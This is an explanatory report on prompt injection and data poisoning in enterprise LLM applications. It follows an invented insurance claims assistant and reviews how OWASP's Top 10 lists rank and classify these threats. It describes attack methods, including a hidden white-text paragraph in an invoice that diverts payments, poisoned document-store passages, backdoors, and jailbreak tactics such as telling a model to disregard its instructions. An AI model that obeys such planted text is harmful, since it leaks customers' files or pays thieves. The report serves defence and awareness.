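# Prompt injection and data poisoning in enterprise AI applications, and how OWASP guidance addresses them

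## How a company's AI application is built and what needs protecting

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies use these models to answer customers, search their own records and, increasingly, carry out small tasks without a person involved at each step. Both attacks work through text or data that the company takes in from elsewhere, and they often don't require a break-in.

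Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against the intentions of its developer or user. It is direct when the user types it, and indirect when an attacker hides it in content the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, or of stored data it consults later. Poisoning may make the model perform worse in general or give it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The main difference is that prompt injection acts while the system is running, whereas data poisoning corrupts what the system has learned or stored beforehand.

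OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a US non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, including a ranked list of the risks in LLM applications.

A home insurer's claims assistant is an invented but ordinary example. Policyholders email their claims to the assistant. It reads each email and its attachments, searches a store of policy documents for the terms that apply, drafts a reply, and can pay claims of up to £200 without human approval. It counts as an agent because it chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The insurer bought the underlying model and trained it further on several years of past claims, so that its decisions would resemble those of the company's own claims handlers.

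### What the model learned before the first claim

The model is the part of the application that reads and writes. Its developer made it in stages, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, outlines in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in a body of text too large for anyone to read, much of it gathered from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, may need to be trained on 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the computing power.

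A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so the developer then fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It usually starts with examples of ideal answers. People then compare different answers, and the model learns from these comparisons to favour the kind people prefer. The insurer fine-tuned the model again when it trained it on past claims.

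At least two organisations, the developer and the insurer, have therefore shaped the model. The insurer can look through its own past claims but not the developer's web text, and inspecting the finished parameters will not reveal whether someone tampered with that text. Fine-tuning also leaves some of the claims files inside the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers recovered training text from GPT-2 and later from a deployed version of ChatGPT, and concludes that a model is a container of data as well as a function.

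### One claim, from email to payment

A policyholder emails to say that a pipe has burst under the kitchen sink, and attaches a plumber's invoice for £180. Before the model, the email goes to the orchestration layer, which is ordinary software that assembles the model's input and handles its output.

That input begins with the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt. The claims assistant's system prompt might be a page long and tell it to handle only home claims, quote the clause it relies on, never pay more than £200, and never discuss another customer's file. The application puts this text before every query. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) likens the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as the engine that runs it. This describes the system prompt's role well but overstates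 its control over the model. A processor executes its program as written, whereas a £200 limit that exists only in the system prompt is one more piece of text influencing what the model writes next, and the model may not follow it.

The next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document store and adding the passages found to the model's input before it answers. A retriever converts the claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored passages with similar embeddings. For the burst pipe, it might return the clause on escape of water, the exclusion for slow leaks, and a note from someone else's similar claim. The search measures only similarity, so the insurer has to add any rules about who may see which passage. Darapaneni and colleagues follow a request through a comparable assistant at an Indian insurer and give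 the example of an officer who may see one claim because it is in her queue, but not the claim with the next number.

Memory works similarly, except that the assistant writes some of the entries itself. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a design in which either the surrounding software or the agent can add an entry, and a search step later inserts a limited selection of entries into the next prompt. The claims assistant might store a note that this policyholder claimed for a stolen bicycle in March.

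The system prompt, email, retrieved passages, memory entries, tool descriptions and results of earlier steps all go into the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one response. A claims handler could easily tell company policy from a customer's story, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, without separate channels for instructions and data. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in LLM applications to this lack of separation.

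The model then produces text, which is all it can do. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that software executes. Here that might be a request to look up the policy, followed by a request to pay £180 into the account on file. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the surrounding system holds the code behind each tool and the credentials the tool needs. That system can also check, alter or block a proposed call before anything happens, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of data leaks through tool calls, includes in its model of how such applications run. The insurer can therefore put ordinary code, which clever wording does not sway, between the model's request and the payment.

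The result of each call usually goes back into the context window, and the model writes again. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, simplifies this cycle to four steps (plan, select a tool, execute, update the state), which repeat until the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

Records of the burst-pipe claim remain after the insurer pays it. The reply is in the policyholder's inbox, the decision is in the claim file, a summary is in the system's memory, and the full exchange is in the logs. When the insurer next fine-tunes the model on recent claims, the email about the kitchen sink will be among the examples. Darapaneni and colleagues think the danger of this arrangement is that what the system retrieves, generates and remembers comes back to it as context and training data.

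### Where outsiders can write

A trust boundary is a point where text or data from people the company does not control enters a part of the system that relies on it. The claims assistant has several, and the inbox is the most obvious.

| Place | Who outside the company can put text there | When the text takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the claims address | As soon as the assistant opens the email |
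| Document store | Surveyors and repairers whose reports the insurer files there; claimants, where case notes quote them | When a search returns the passage, perhaps months later |
| Tool descriptions and results | Suppliers of bought-in services; anyone who can edit a page or record that a tool fetches | During the request |
| Memory | Claimants, through the assistant's summaries of their emails | On later claims |
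| Fine-tuning data | Past claimants and anyone else whose words are in the old files | After the next round of fine-tuning |
| Pretraining data | Anyone who publishes on the public web | Before the insurer bought the model |

Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked part of the model's input. The model reads them in its context window to determine when each tool applies and how to call it. Outside services can now supply these descriptions themselves through a shared format called the Model Context Protocol. For example, when an insurer adds a third-party address checker, it also adds the supplier's description to the model's input. An outsider can also tamper with the model itself by publishing a doctored version for other companies to adopt.

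One piece of text can cross several of these boundaries. A sentence hidden in the plumber's invoice may act at once, as an indirect prompt injection. It may also be saved in a memory entry, and a year later it may be part of the model's training data. Prompt injection and data poisoning can therefore enter an application by the same routes, and the distinction between them is least clear in the document store. Someone who plants a passage there has corrupted stored data, but if the passage contains instructions, it also works as a prompt injection when a search returns it. NIST uses "data poisoning" for attacks that involve control over training data, and classifies tampering with documents that the model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* uses a wider definition that includes data an application converts into embeddings. The wider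 definition suits a company cleaning up after an attack, because a planted passage keeps working until someone finds and deletes it.

The importance of an entry point depends on what an attacker can reach through it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a prompt injection can do as much harm as an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the claims assistant, those tools are a mailbox that writes in the insurer's name, a search across other people's files, and a payment system. The agent's credentials also need protecting. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, notes that these are commonly stored in a plain file on the device, and that a tool typically runs with the agent's own access to the file system, so a malicious third-party tool could read them.

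### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm to an information system by which of three properties it affects. The US government's definitions of these properties are in a 2004 NIST standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, and its loss is "the unauthorized disclosure of information". The claims assistant breaches confidentiality if its reply about the burst pipe includes the neighbour's claim and bank details because the search returned that file and the model copied from it. Confidentiality can also be lost without an attacker. Darapaneni and colleagues recall that in April 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted proprietary source code into a public chatbot to have it checked, and so disclosed it to a third party. An insurer whose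 model runs on a supplier's servers also sends every context window to a third party, and is protected only by the contract's terms on retention and training. The store of embeddings needs as much protection as the files themselves, since researchers have shown that most of the original text can be recovered from an embedding.

Integrity, in the same standard, means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It fails if a hidden line in the invoice leads the assistant to pay the £180 into a stranger's account, or if the assistant pays for damage that the policy excludes. The second error can also happen without an attack, because models sometimes invent a clause or contradict the one they were given, and the retriever may not have fetched the exclusion. A wrong payment on its own is therefore weak evidence of an attack. To find the cause, the insurer needs a record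 of what was in the context window at the time.

Availability means that people can reach and use information and the system that holds it. The standard counts any disruption of that access or use as a loss, according to an extract reproduced by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project. Someone might send the claims address several hundred emails with long attachments, each setting off a chain of searches, until genuine claims wait for days or the month's computing budget runs out. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a generative system under load may switch to a smaller model or skip retrieval instead of stopping. If the assistant skipped retrieval, it would keep answering without the policy wording, and the insurer would see a run of poor decisions rather than an outage.

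Each attack can threaten more than one of these properties. OWASP's 2025 entry calls data poisoning an integrity attack because tampered training data makes a model's outputs less accurate, but NIST lists it under availability as well. NIST also places indirect prompt injection under all three headings (it calls the first "privacy") because attackers can use the same technique for different goals. The hidden sentence in the plumber's invoice could make the assistant leak a file, redirect a payment or become unavailable for an afternoon, depending on what the attacker wrote.

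## What OWASP publishes and how it ranks the two threats

OWASP's best-known publication on LLM security is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list that explains each risk, gives examples of attacks and suggests defences. Prompt injection ranked first in all three editions, which OWASP labels 2023, 2025 and 2026. Data poisoning ranked third, then fourth, then fifth.

OWASP is not a regulator, and it offers the list and its other documents as voluntary guidance. But Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. The home insurer with the claims assistant could easily have to fill in a security questionnaire with one question for each of the ten entries.

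### Three editions of the list

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when OWASP drew up the first list. Prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Careful programming largely prevents SQL injection, and the community assumed it would be enough for prompt injection too. Wilson says that assumption has proved false and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

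The 2023 list ranked "Training Data Poisoning" third. The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, moved it to fourth and renamed it "Data and Model Poisoning" because attackers were no longer confined to the training stage. It also added two entries that matter for planted text, "System Prompt Leakage" and "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". The latter covers flaws in the similarity search that RAG depends on. To make room, OWASP folded "Model Theft" into another entry and split "Insecure Plugin Design" between two others.

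The 2026 edition has 122 pages, up from 46, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), but it adds no new categories. OWASP put newer attacks into existing entries because, according to Respan, new entries would have been short on content and fragmented the list without benefit. The prompt injection entry now includes instructions hidden in images and audio. The poisoning entry now includes attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a backdoor.

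| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | None |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | None |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Up 3 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Down 1 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Up 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Up 2 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure (in 2025, System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | Down 1 |
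| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Down 1 |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Down 5 |

Poisoning's latest fall has little significance because it came from another entry's rise. Excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools, access or freedom than their job requires, jumped from sixth to third and pushed both supply chain and poisoning down a place, leaving those two in the same order. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, gives a similar explanation for the larger drop in improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before another program uses it. That entry fell because the risks above it became more urgent, and OWASP widened the entry's scope.

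Accounts of the new edition also disagree about which entry rose furthest. The table shows that it was unbounded consumption, which covers attacks and accidents that run up computing costs or exhaust a service. It rose four places, as Citadelo correctly reports. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, wrongly calls excessive agency the biggest climb, though it rose only three. Excessive agency's rise may still matter more to a company deciding what to fix, since it reached the top three.

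Because OWASP renumbered the list, a finding filed under "LLM04" without a year could mean data and model poisoning (LLM04:2025) or supply chain (LLM04:2026). OWASP's website initially added to the confusion. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found on 12 August that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries and stated that no newer version existed. The publication date is unclear. OWASP (2026) gives 3 August on its download page, but the cover first gave 4 August, and by Eric's second check OWASP had changed the date in the document to pending.

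### One planted document, three entries

The two threats overlap in a document store, and so do their entries in the OWASP list. Suppose a dishonest repairer files a report with the insurer that misstates what the policy covers, and the claims assistant later retrieves it. In the 2026 edition, this could count as data and model poisoning, because that entry covers corruption wherever an application takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. If the report also contains an instruction to the assistant, it is prompt injection. If the repairer worded the report so that the similarity search would return it for unrelated claims, the vector and embedding weaknesses entry applies as well. Respan explains that the attacks in this last entry exploit how the search works and often succeed when the retrieved text contains no instructions.

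In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang, a practitioner who contributed to the first edition, complained that OWASP had confused the two threats and proposed distinguishing them by the attacker's aim. An attack is poisoning if the attacker adds junk to a system so that the model repeats it, and prompt injection if the attacker tries to control the model's output directly and precisely. By this test, the repairer's false statement is poisoning and the instruction is prompt injection, even if both are in the same paragraph.

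The test is useful for working out what happened, although it requires knowing what the attacker wanted. It is less useful for deciding what to do, since the insurer must delete the report either way. It matters most for counting attacks of each kind, which OWASP first attempted in 2026.

### How OWASP produced the 2026 ranking

OWASP based the earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which found that 6,639 of the records (about 86%) had enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough incident data to significantly influence the rankings.

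Incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for the other three quarters, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the views of hundreds of specialists. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incidents differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to change the whole list.

The two sources agreed on several entries. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high on both, and OWASP is most confident in its position. Excessive agency also ranked high on both, which is why it rose. The sources disagreed sharply only on misinformation and prompt injection. Voters put misinformation, meaning wrong but credible output that a person or program relies on, near the bottom, while the incident count put it near the top. It ended up seventh. Voters put prompt injection first, but on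 incidents alone it would not have made the top ten.

This makes the 75/25 split harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have scored

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

If sensitive information disclosure was second on both measures, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined the two sources in some other way. It may have used scores that preserved the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, or the project's leaders may have adjusted the result. Either would be reasonable, but the published weights alone are not enough to reproduce the order.

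A count of incidents also leaves out severity, so a chatbot that misquotes a delivery date and an agent that empties an account each count as one incident. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another security company's commentary, concludes from the misinformation result that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but the data show only that misinformation appears often in the records.

OWASP's corpus also probably covers failures in shared software better than failures inside companies, because of where its records come from. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations install, so that those organisations know to update them. The insurer's claims assistant is a one-off, so if someone tricked it into paying a stranger, the insurer would fix it and perhaps tell its regulator, but would have no reason to enter the flaw in a public database.

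### Why prompt injection is scarce in the records

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public count understates a risk that experienced teams already guard against. Patel agrees and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

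A serious risk can produce a low count if people defend against it well. Measles, for example, is dangerous but rare where nearly everyone is vaccinated. But with measles there are unvaccinated populations to compare against, and OWASP's explanation needs a similar check. Without one, both a high count and a low count could be taken as evidence of a serious risk, since a low count could always be attributed to people's defenses.

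Some statements by OWASP's own people conflict with the view that defences are the main reason for the low incident count. Two months before the new edition, the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel told a security conference that prompt injection remained an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson thinks attackers are pulling ahead. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route. If defences were the main reason for the low count, attacks through undefended routes should be causing incidents.

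These statements can be partly reconciled, because a company that can't stop its model from being fooled may still prevent serious harm by limiting what the model can do. The attack then fools the model but causes nothing worth reporting. This version of the defence effect is plausible for companies with good security teams. It is less plausible for everyone else. Many companies have deployed agents quickly, and they can't have restricted any they don't know about. According to Mend.io's commentary, very few enterprises have a defensible inventory of the AI components that can act on their systems.

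Sensitive information disclosure also fits poorly with OWASP's explanation. Companies have worked to protect confidential data since long before LLMs, and they spend heavily on it. If effort alone kept incidents out of the records, disclosure would be scarce there too, but it is near the top. Leaks may well be harder to hide, because privacy law often requires companies to report them, but then the count depends on reporting rules as well as on defence.

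A more mundane explanation is that people classify incidents by their consequences. If the hidden line in the plumber's invoice makes the claims assistant email a neighbour's file to a stranger, the insurer's report describes a leak of personal data, which looks like sensitive information disclosure. If the line makes the assistant pay the wrong account, the report describes an agent that could move money without anyone checking, which looks like excessive agency. Prompt injection caused both incidents, but each report might give it only a sentence or leave it out.

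OWASP's definitions encourage this. According to Respan's account of the 2026 entry, excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from manipulated or mistaken output, regardless of what made the model misbehave, so an attack on an agent will nearly always qualify. The incident records also fit this explanation. The three entries that stand out in them are disclosure, excessive agency and misinformation, which all describe either the final harm or what allowed it, while prompt injection describes how the attack began.

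How much this matters depends on whether each incident got one label or several, as some other collections allow. OWASP's own roundup for the first quarter of 2026 covered eight incidents and matched each to both the LLM list and the separate list for agents, according to Claw Times. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset on Hugging Face, stores the OWASP categories for each record as a list, so a search for prompt injection also finds incidents that have other labels. (It has 7,725 records, almost as many as OWASP's corpus, but the two are separate.) The dataset also marks whether a person curated or reviewed each record or whether the labelling was automatic. That distinction would matter for OWASP's classifiers too, since a program labelling a short incident report can only use the causes its author mentioned.

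Many victims will also not know the cause. Unless the insurer kept a record of the context window, a wrong payment looks like an ordinary model error and may be counted as misinformation.

Filing incidents by consequence probably explains more of the gap than strong defences do, because it also predicts which other categories rank high. Both can contribute, and the published totals can't separate their effects. A recount that recorded each incident's cause and consequence separately would help considerably. So would comparing companies that defend against prompt injection with companies that don't, since the second group should have more incidents if defences work. Until then, the low count is equally poor evidence that prompt injection is rare and that defences work.

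Poisoning is hard to see for a different reason. A backdoored model behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger, so routine tests pass and there is nothing to report. Even after the trigger, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. If the repairer's false report leads the assistant to quote cover that doesn't exist, the insurer will see misinformation, and only a search through the document store will reveal that somebody planted the report. Poisoning's fifth place therefore rests mostly on what practitioners believe, adjusted somewhat using records that would miss much of it.

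### What the other documents are for

OWASP now publishes the LLM list alongside related lists, and has tried to draw clearer boundaries between them. The 2026 edition of the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and affect other systems, OWASP also refers readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The first edition of that list is dated 2026, but OWASP published it on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Both lists apply to the claims assistant, because it reads and answers emails, which the LLM list covers, and also pays claims and remembers customers, which the agentic list covers. The agentic list has a separate entry, ASI06, for memory and context poisoning.

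Two further documents help with building such agents. *Securing Agentic Applications*, which reached its second version in November 2026, is for designers and developers. OWASP received the Agent Control Standard as a donation and announced it in September 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as extending the project's advice towards enforcement at run time, while the agent is working. For example, a rule could block a payment over £200 when the assistant requests it. For managers, OWASP released a maturity framework in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it should help organisations add the governance their deployed agents still need.

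Unlike these publications, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is meant to give auditors exact requirements that they can mark as met or not met. This makes it the closest of OWASP's AI publications to a specification. It takes the same approach as OWASP's long-standing Application Security Verification Standard, a detailed list of controls to verify in conventional software.

The AI Testing Guide explains how to test AI systems. Version 1 covers fairness, reliability and privacy as well as attacks, on the grounds that a system can be secure and still not deserve trust. The separate GenAI Red Teaming Guide explains how to use simulated attacks to test the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour in operation. OWASP also provides FinBot, an imitation financial-services application that people can practise attacking without harming anyone.

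Two other OWASP efforts focus on data and its origins, both of which matter for poisoning. The GenAI Data Security guidance covers risks to the data that generative systems learn from, retrieve and produce. OWASP's work on an AI bill of materials concerns provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. For the claims assistant, it would list the bought-in model and its version, the fine-tuning datasets, and any other outside components. If a supplier announced that an attacker had tampered with one of its models, the insurer could find out in minutes whether it was using that model.

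The AI Exchange is the oldest of OWASP's AI projects and the widest in scope. It began in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide, before the first LLM list, and took its present name a year later. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes it as a resource for AI and data-centric systems in general, so it also applies to systems with no language model, such as a classifier that flags suspicious claims. It is an open website that contributors update continuously rather than in annual editions. In March 2025, OWASP gave flagship status to both the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, which produces the Top 10 lists. The AI Exchange also has a route into formal regulation. The OWASP AI Exchange reports that one of its leading figures works on two international standards for AI security, ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091, and is a co-editor for the European standards that support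 the EU AI Act.

The 2026 edition has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine external and OWASP frameworks, so companies that already follow one of them can see how OWASP's advice relates to it. The nine include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The appendix names the version of each framework it used, so that the references stay accurate when a framework is revised. The GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, which OWASP highlighted in September 2026, does a similar job for OWASP's generative AI guidance as a whole.

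OWASP also publishes quarterly roundups of real attacks. The July to September 2026 roundup labels its cases using the new LLM list and the agentic list, and OWASP describes it as a selection of major incidents and disclosures. The roundups are more useful for understanding how an attack unfolded than for estimating how common it is.

### Criticism of the lists

The most detailed criticism of how OWASP treats poisoning came from rharang in January 2025. Rharang thought the prompt injection entry was solid, with reasonable defences and realistic scenarios, and considered it the most important one to get right. But rharang thought the poisoning entry overlapped heavily with the supply chain entry and omitted the most important defence, controlling who can change the training data. Rharang considered OWASP's recommendation to track versions of the data worthwhile but secondary, since cleaning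 a dataset achieves little if someone can contaminate it again.

The entry also suggested using federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays in several places, to test whether the model resists attack. Rharang pointed out that federated learning is a privacy measure used during training, not a robustness test. The supply chain entry recommended searching training data for anomalies. Rharang doubted that this would find malicious examples and had not seen anyone demonstrate it at scale.

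These were one practitioner's views of the 2025 edition, and rharang added that having the list was better than not having it. At least one complaint is now out of date. Rharang called the name System Prompt Leakage misleading because the real danger is believing that a system prompt can be kept secret. OWASP has renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the context window.

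Rharang also questioned whether misinformation belongs on a list of security risks, and the incident data has made that question more pressing. Including it makes the list about everything that goes wrong with LLM applications, and a security team will find that a large part of the problem involves no adversary. But if misinformation is left out, the team may ignore failures that hide successful attacks. That seems worse, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model invented it or found it in a planted document.

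The 2026 edition's direction is also disputed. Its central advice is to accept that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed, and to design the rest of the application so that they do little harm. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, accepts the principle but told ReversingLabs that he fears security teams will respond by adding approval steps in front of every agent. An agent generates its behaviour anew each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it beforehand. He would rather give agents enough freedom to detect and repair their own failures, so he is sceptical of excessive agency's high rank.

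Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, takes the opposite view in the same article. He argues that permissions should determine what a fooled model can do, and that ordinary software can enforce them reliably even when the model is unpredictable. Hayes is more convincing for an application like the claims assistant, because the insurer can stop it from paying more than £200 without predicting what it will write. Maccherone's point is stronger where permitted actions are dangerous in the wrong combination, because a fixed set of permissions will miss some of the harm.

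Cisco has made a broader complaint, that the lists cover the AI lifecycle thinly and are hard to turn into controls. The first criticism is fair for the LLM list. Its supply chain and poisoning entries largely concern what happens before an application goes live, but most of the others assume that it is already running, and none is devoted to retiring a model or disposing of its data. The second criticism also has some basis, because an entry may advise a company to minimise an agent's permissions, but the insurer still has to decide which permissions the claims assistant needs, who approves them and how to notice if they grow.

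The usual reply is that a Top 10 is meant to raise awareness, and that the companion documents supply the requirements. That fits OWASP's description of the initiative as an effort to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks. The division is also sensible, because a list short enough for a board to read can't also serve as a test specification, and the AISVS, the AI Testing Guide and the AI Exchange contain much of the detail that Cisco finds missing.

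But the reply works only for companies that read past the list, and companies that treat the list as a baseline have little reason to. The insurer might hire testers to attack the claims assistant by email and receive a clean report organised under ten headings. The testers would have tested properly for prompt injection but not for poisoning, which, as Respan notes, requires access to the build process, the model store and the routes by which data comes in. Respan advises labelling such entries as untested rather than counting them as passes.

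## How prompt injection works

A prompt injection succeeds when a model follows instructions in an attacker's text instead of treating them as content to read. An AI assistant that processes claims can't avoid such text because it has to read what strangers send.

A model picks each new token by estimating

P(next token | every token so far),

which is the probability of each possible continuation given everything in the context window. The system prompt, the policyholder's email and the retrieved policy clause are all to the right of the bar, and nothing in the expression ranks one above another.

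Developers try to make the model give the system prompt more weight than the user's message. They separate the two with special markers and train the model to favor the system prompt. But the model processes the markers as tokens, like the rest of the text, and favoring the system prompt is only a tendency learned in training. An operating system, by comparison, blocks an ordinary user from deleting someone else's files, however the user words the request.

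### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to most databases. Suppose the insurer's staff look up claims by surname, and badly written software builds the command by pasting the surname between two single quotation marks. If the surname is O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database reads "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can instead put a valid command after the apostrophe, and the database will run it. David C notes that this can let an attacker copy or change the entire database through one innocent-looking field on a web page.

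Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The software sends the database a command with a placeholder for a value, such as a surname, and sends the value separately. The database parses the command before filling in the placeholder, so nothing in the surname can change the command. This works even on attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

David C argues that the fix for SQL injection can't be applied to LLMs. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. An LLM only predicts the next token, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer its developer's instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way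 programmers can mitigate SQL injection. *Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange, gives the same explanation and finds no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Even a model with separate channels for instructions and data would have to decide which requests in the data to act on. A surname is never a command, but an email to the claims assistant is full of legitimate requests. "Please pay the plumber directly" is part of the claim, and the assistant should act on it if the policy allows. Ignoring every request in an email would make the assistant safe but useless. In its advice on detecting attacks, OWASP notes that detectors may need special adjustment for agents that normally process data containing instructions, such as support tickets.

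David C would rather compare the model to a confused deputy, an old term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check on whose authority it is acting. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they have no dependable way to make that check. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and reconsidering the use of an LLM if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The home insurer could probably tolerate an occasional wrong payment of £180, but it should be more reluctant to let the same assistant settle a £200,000 fire claim.

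This argument rules out a guarantee, but how often a well-trained model will fail has to be measured. A low failure rate is less reassuring against an attacker than against accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 1,000 emails has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

In the talk Poireault reported, OWASP's Ariel Fogel was more open to a technical fix than David C is. He described the defences companies need until models and the software that runs them can firmly enforce privilege separation. A future design might attach a tamper-proof label to each token, much as some ARM processors tag regions of memory by purpose. The system would still have to decide which of a policyholder's requests to grant.

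David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that a decade of data leaks passed before better defaults made it rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. Prompt injection also lacks a complete fix like the one web developers could adopt against SQL injection.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

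In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. OWASP likens it to social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking security rules, but here the target is a model. The user might claim to be a supervisor, ask the model to play a character with no restrictions, or tell it to disregard its earlier instructions. Some attackers use an unusual encoding or a mixture of languages to get a request past a filter. Others split the request into parts that look harmless separately, or begin with innocent questions and move towards the real one over many messages. An assistant that refuses a request at first may comply after this gradual approach, and a check that examines each message on its own can miss it.

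The attacker's gain is usually the answer they receive. In one of OWASP's examples, a customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to use offensive language in 2024, which embarrassed the company. The damage can be greater if the chatbot can spend money, or if the application shares context between users, because one person's instructions may then affect everyone else's answers.

Jailbreaking also starts with the user, but it targets the safety training that the developer used to prevent responses such as instructions for building a bomb. A person can jailbreak a model that isn't part of a company application. OWASP describes two strategies. One exploits conflicts between the model's goals by appealing to its helpfulness until that outweighs its caution. The other uses input, such as an unusual encoding, that the model can interpret from its pretraining but that its safety training didn't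 cover.

OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which is reasonable since the techniques overlap. But a company that treats them as the same problem may buy the wrong protection. Safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse harmless acts such as paying a plumber £180, so a model that no one could jailbreak might still pay £180 to a thief posing as the plumber.

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is often the victim. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this form in 2023 and demonstrated it on applications including Microsoft's Bing Chat. David C and OWASP both give the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This works even if the model has no tools, because the applicant only wants to change its assessment of the CV.

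| Attack | Who writes the text | Whose rules it breaks | With the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application developer's | A policyholder talks the assistant into paying for excluded damage |
| Jailbreaking | The user | The model developer's | A policyholder gets it to explain how to make a weapon |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in content the model reads | The application developer's, and usually against the user's wishes | A line in someone else's invoice diverts a policyholder's payment |

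An instruction in an insurance claim email can be direct or indirect injection, depending on who counts as the assistant's user. It is direct if the user is the policyholder who sent the email, and indirect if the users are the insurer's staff, because customers' emails are then third-party content. The label matters less than whether the assistant gives the sender more power than they should have.

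### From a planted invoice to a payment

Suppose a fraudster files a small claim for a leaking pipe and attaches an invoice. Below the total, the fraudster has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It is written like a notice from the insurer's finance department and gives a new account number for pipe repair payments. A claims handler who opens the invoice sees nothing odd, but the software that extracts the text copies every word regardless of colour. The insurer then files the extracted text in its document store with the rest of the claim.

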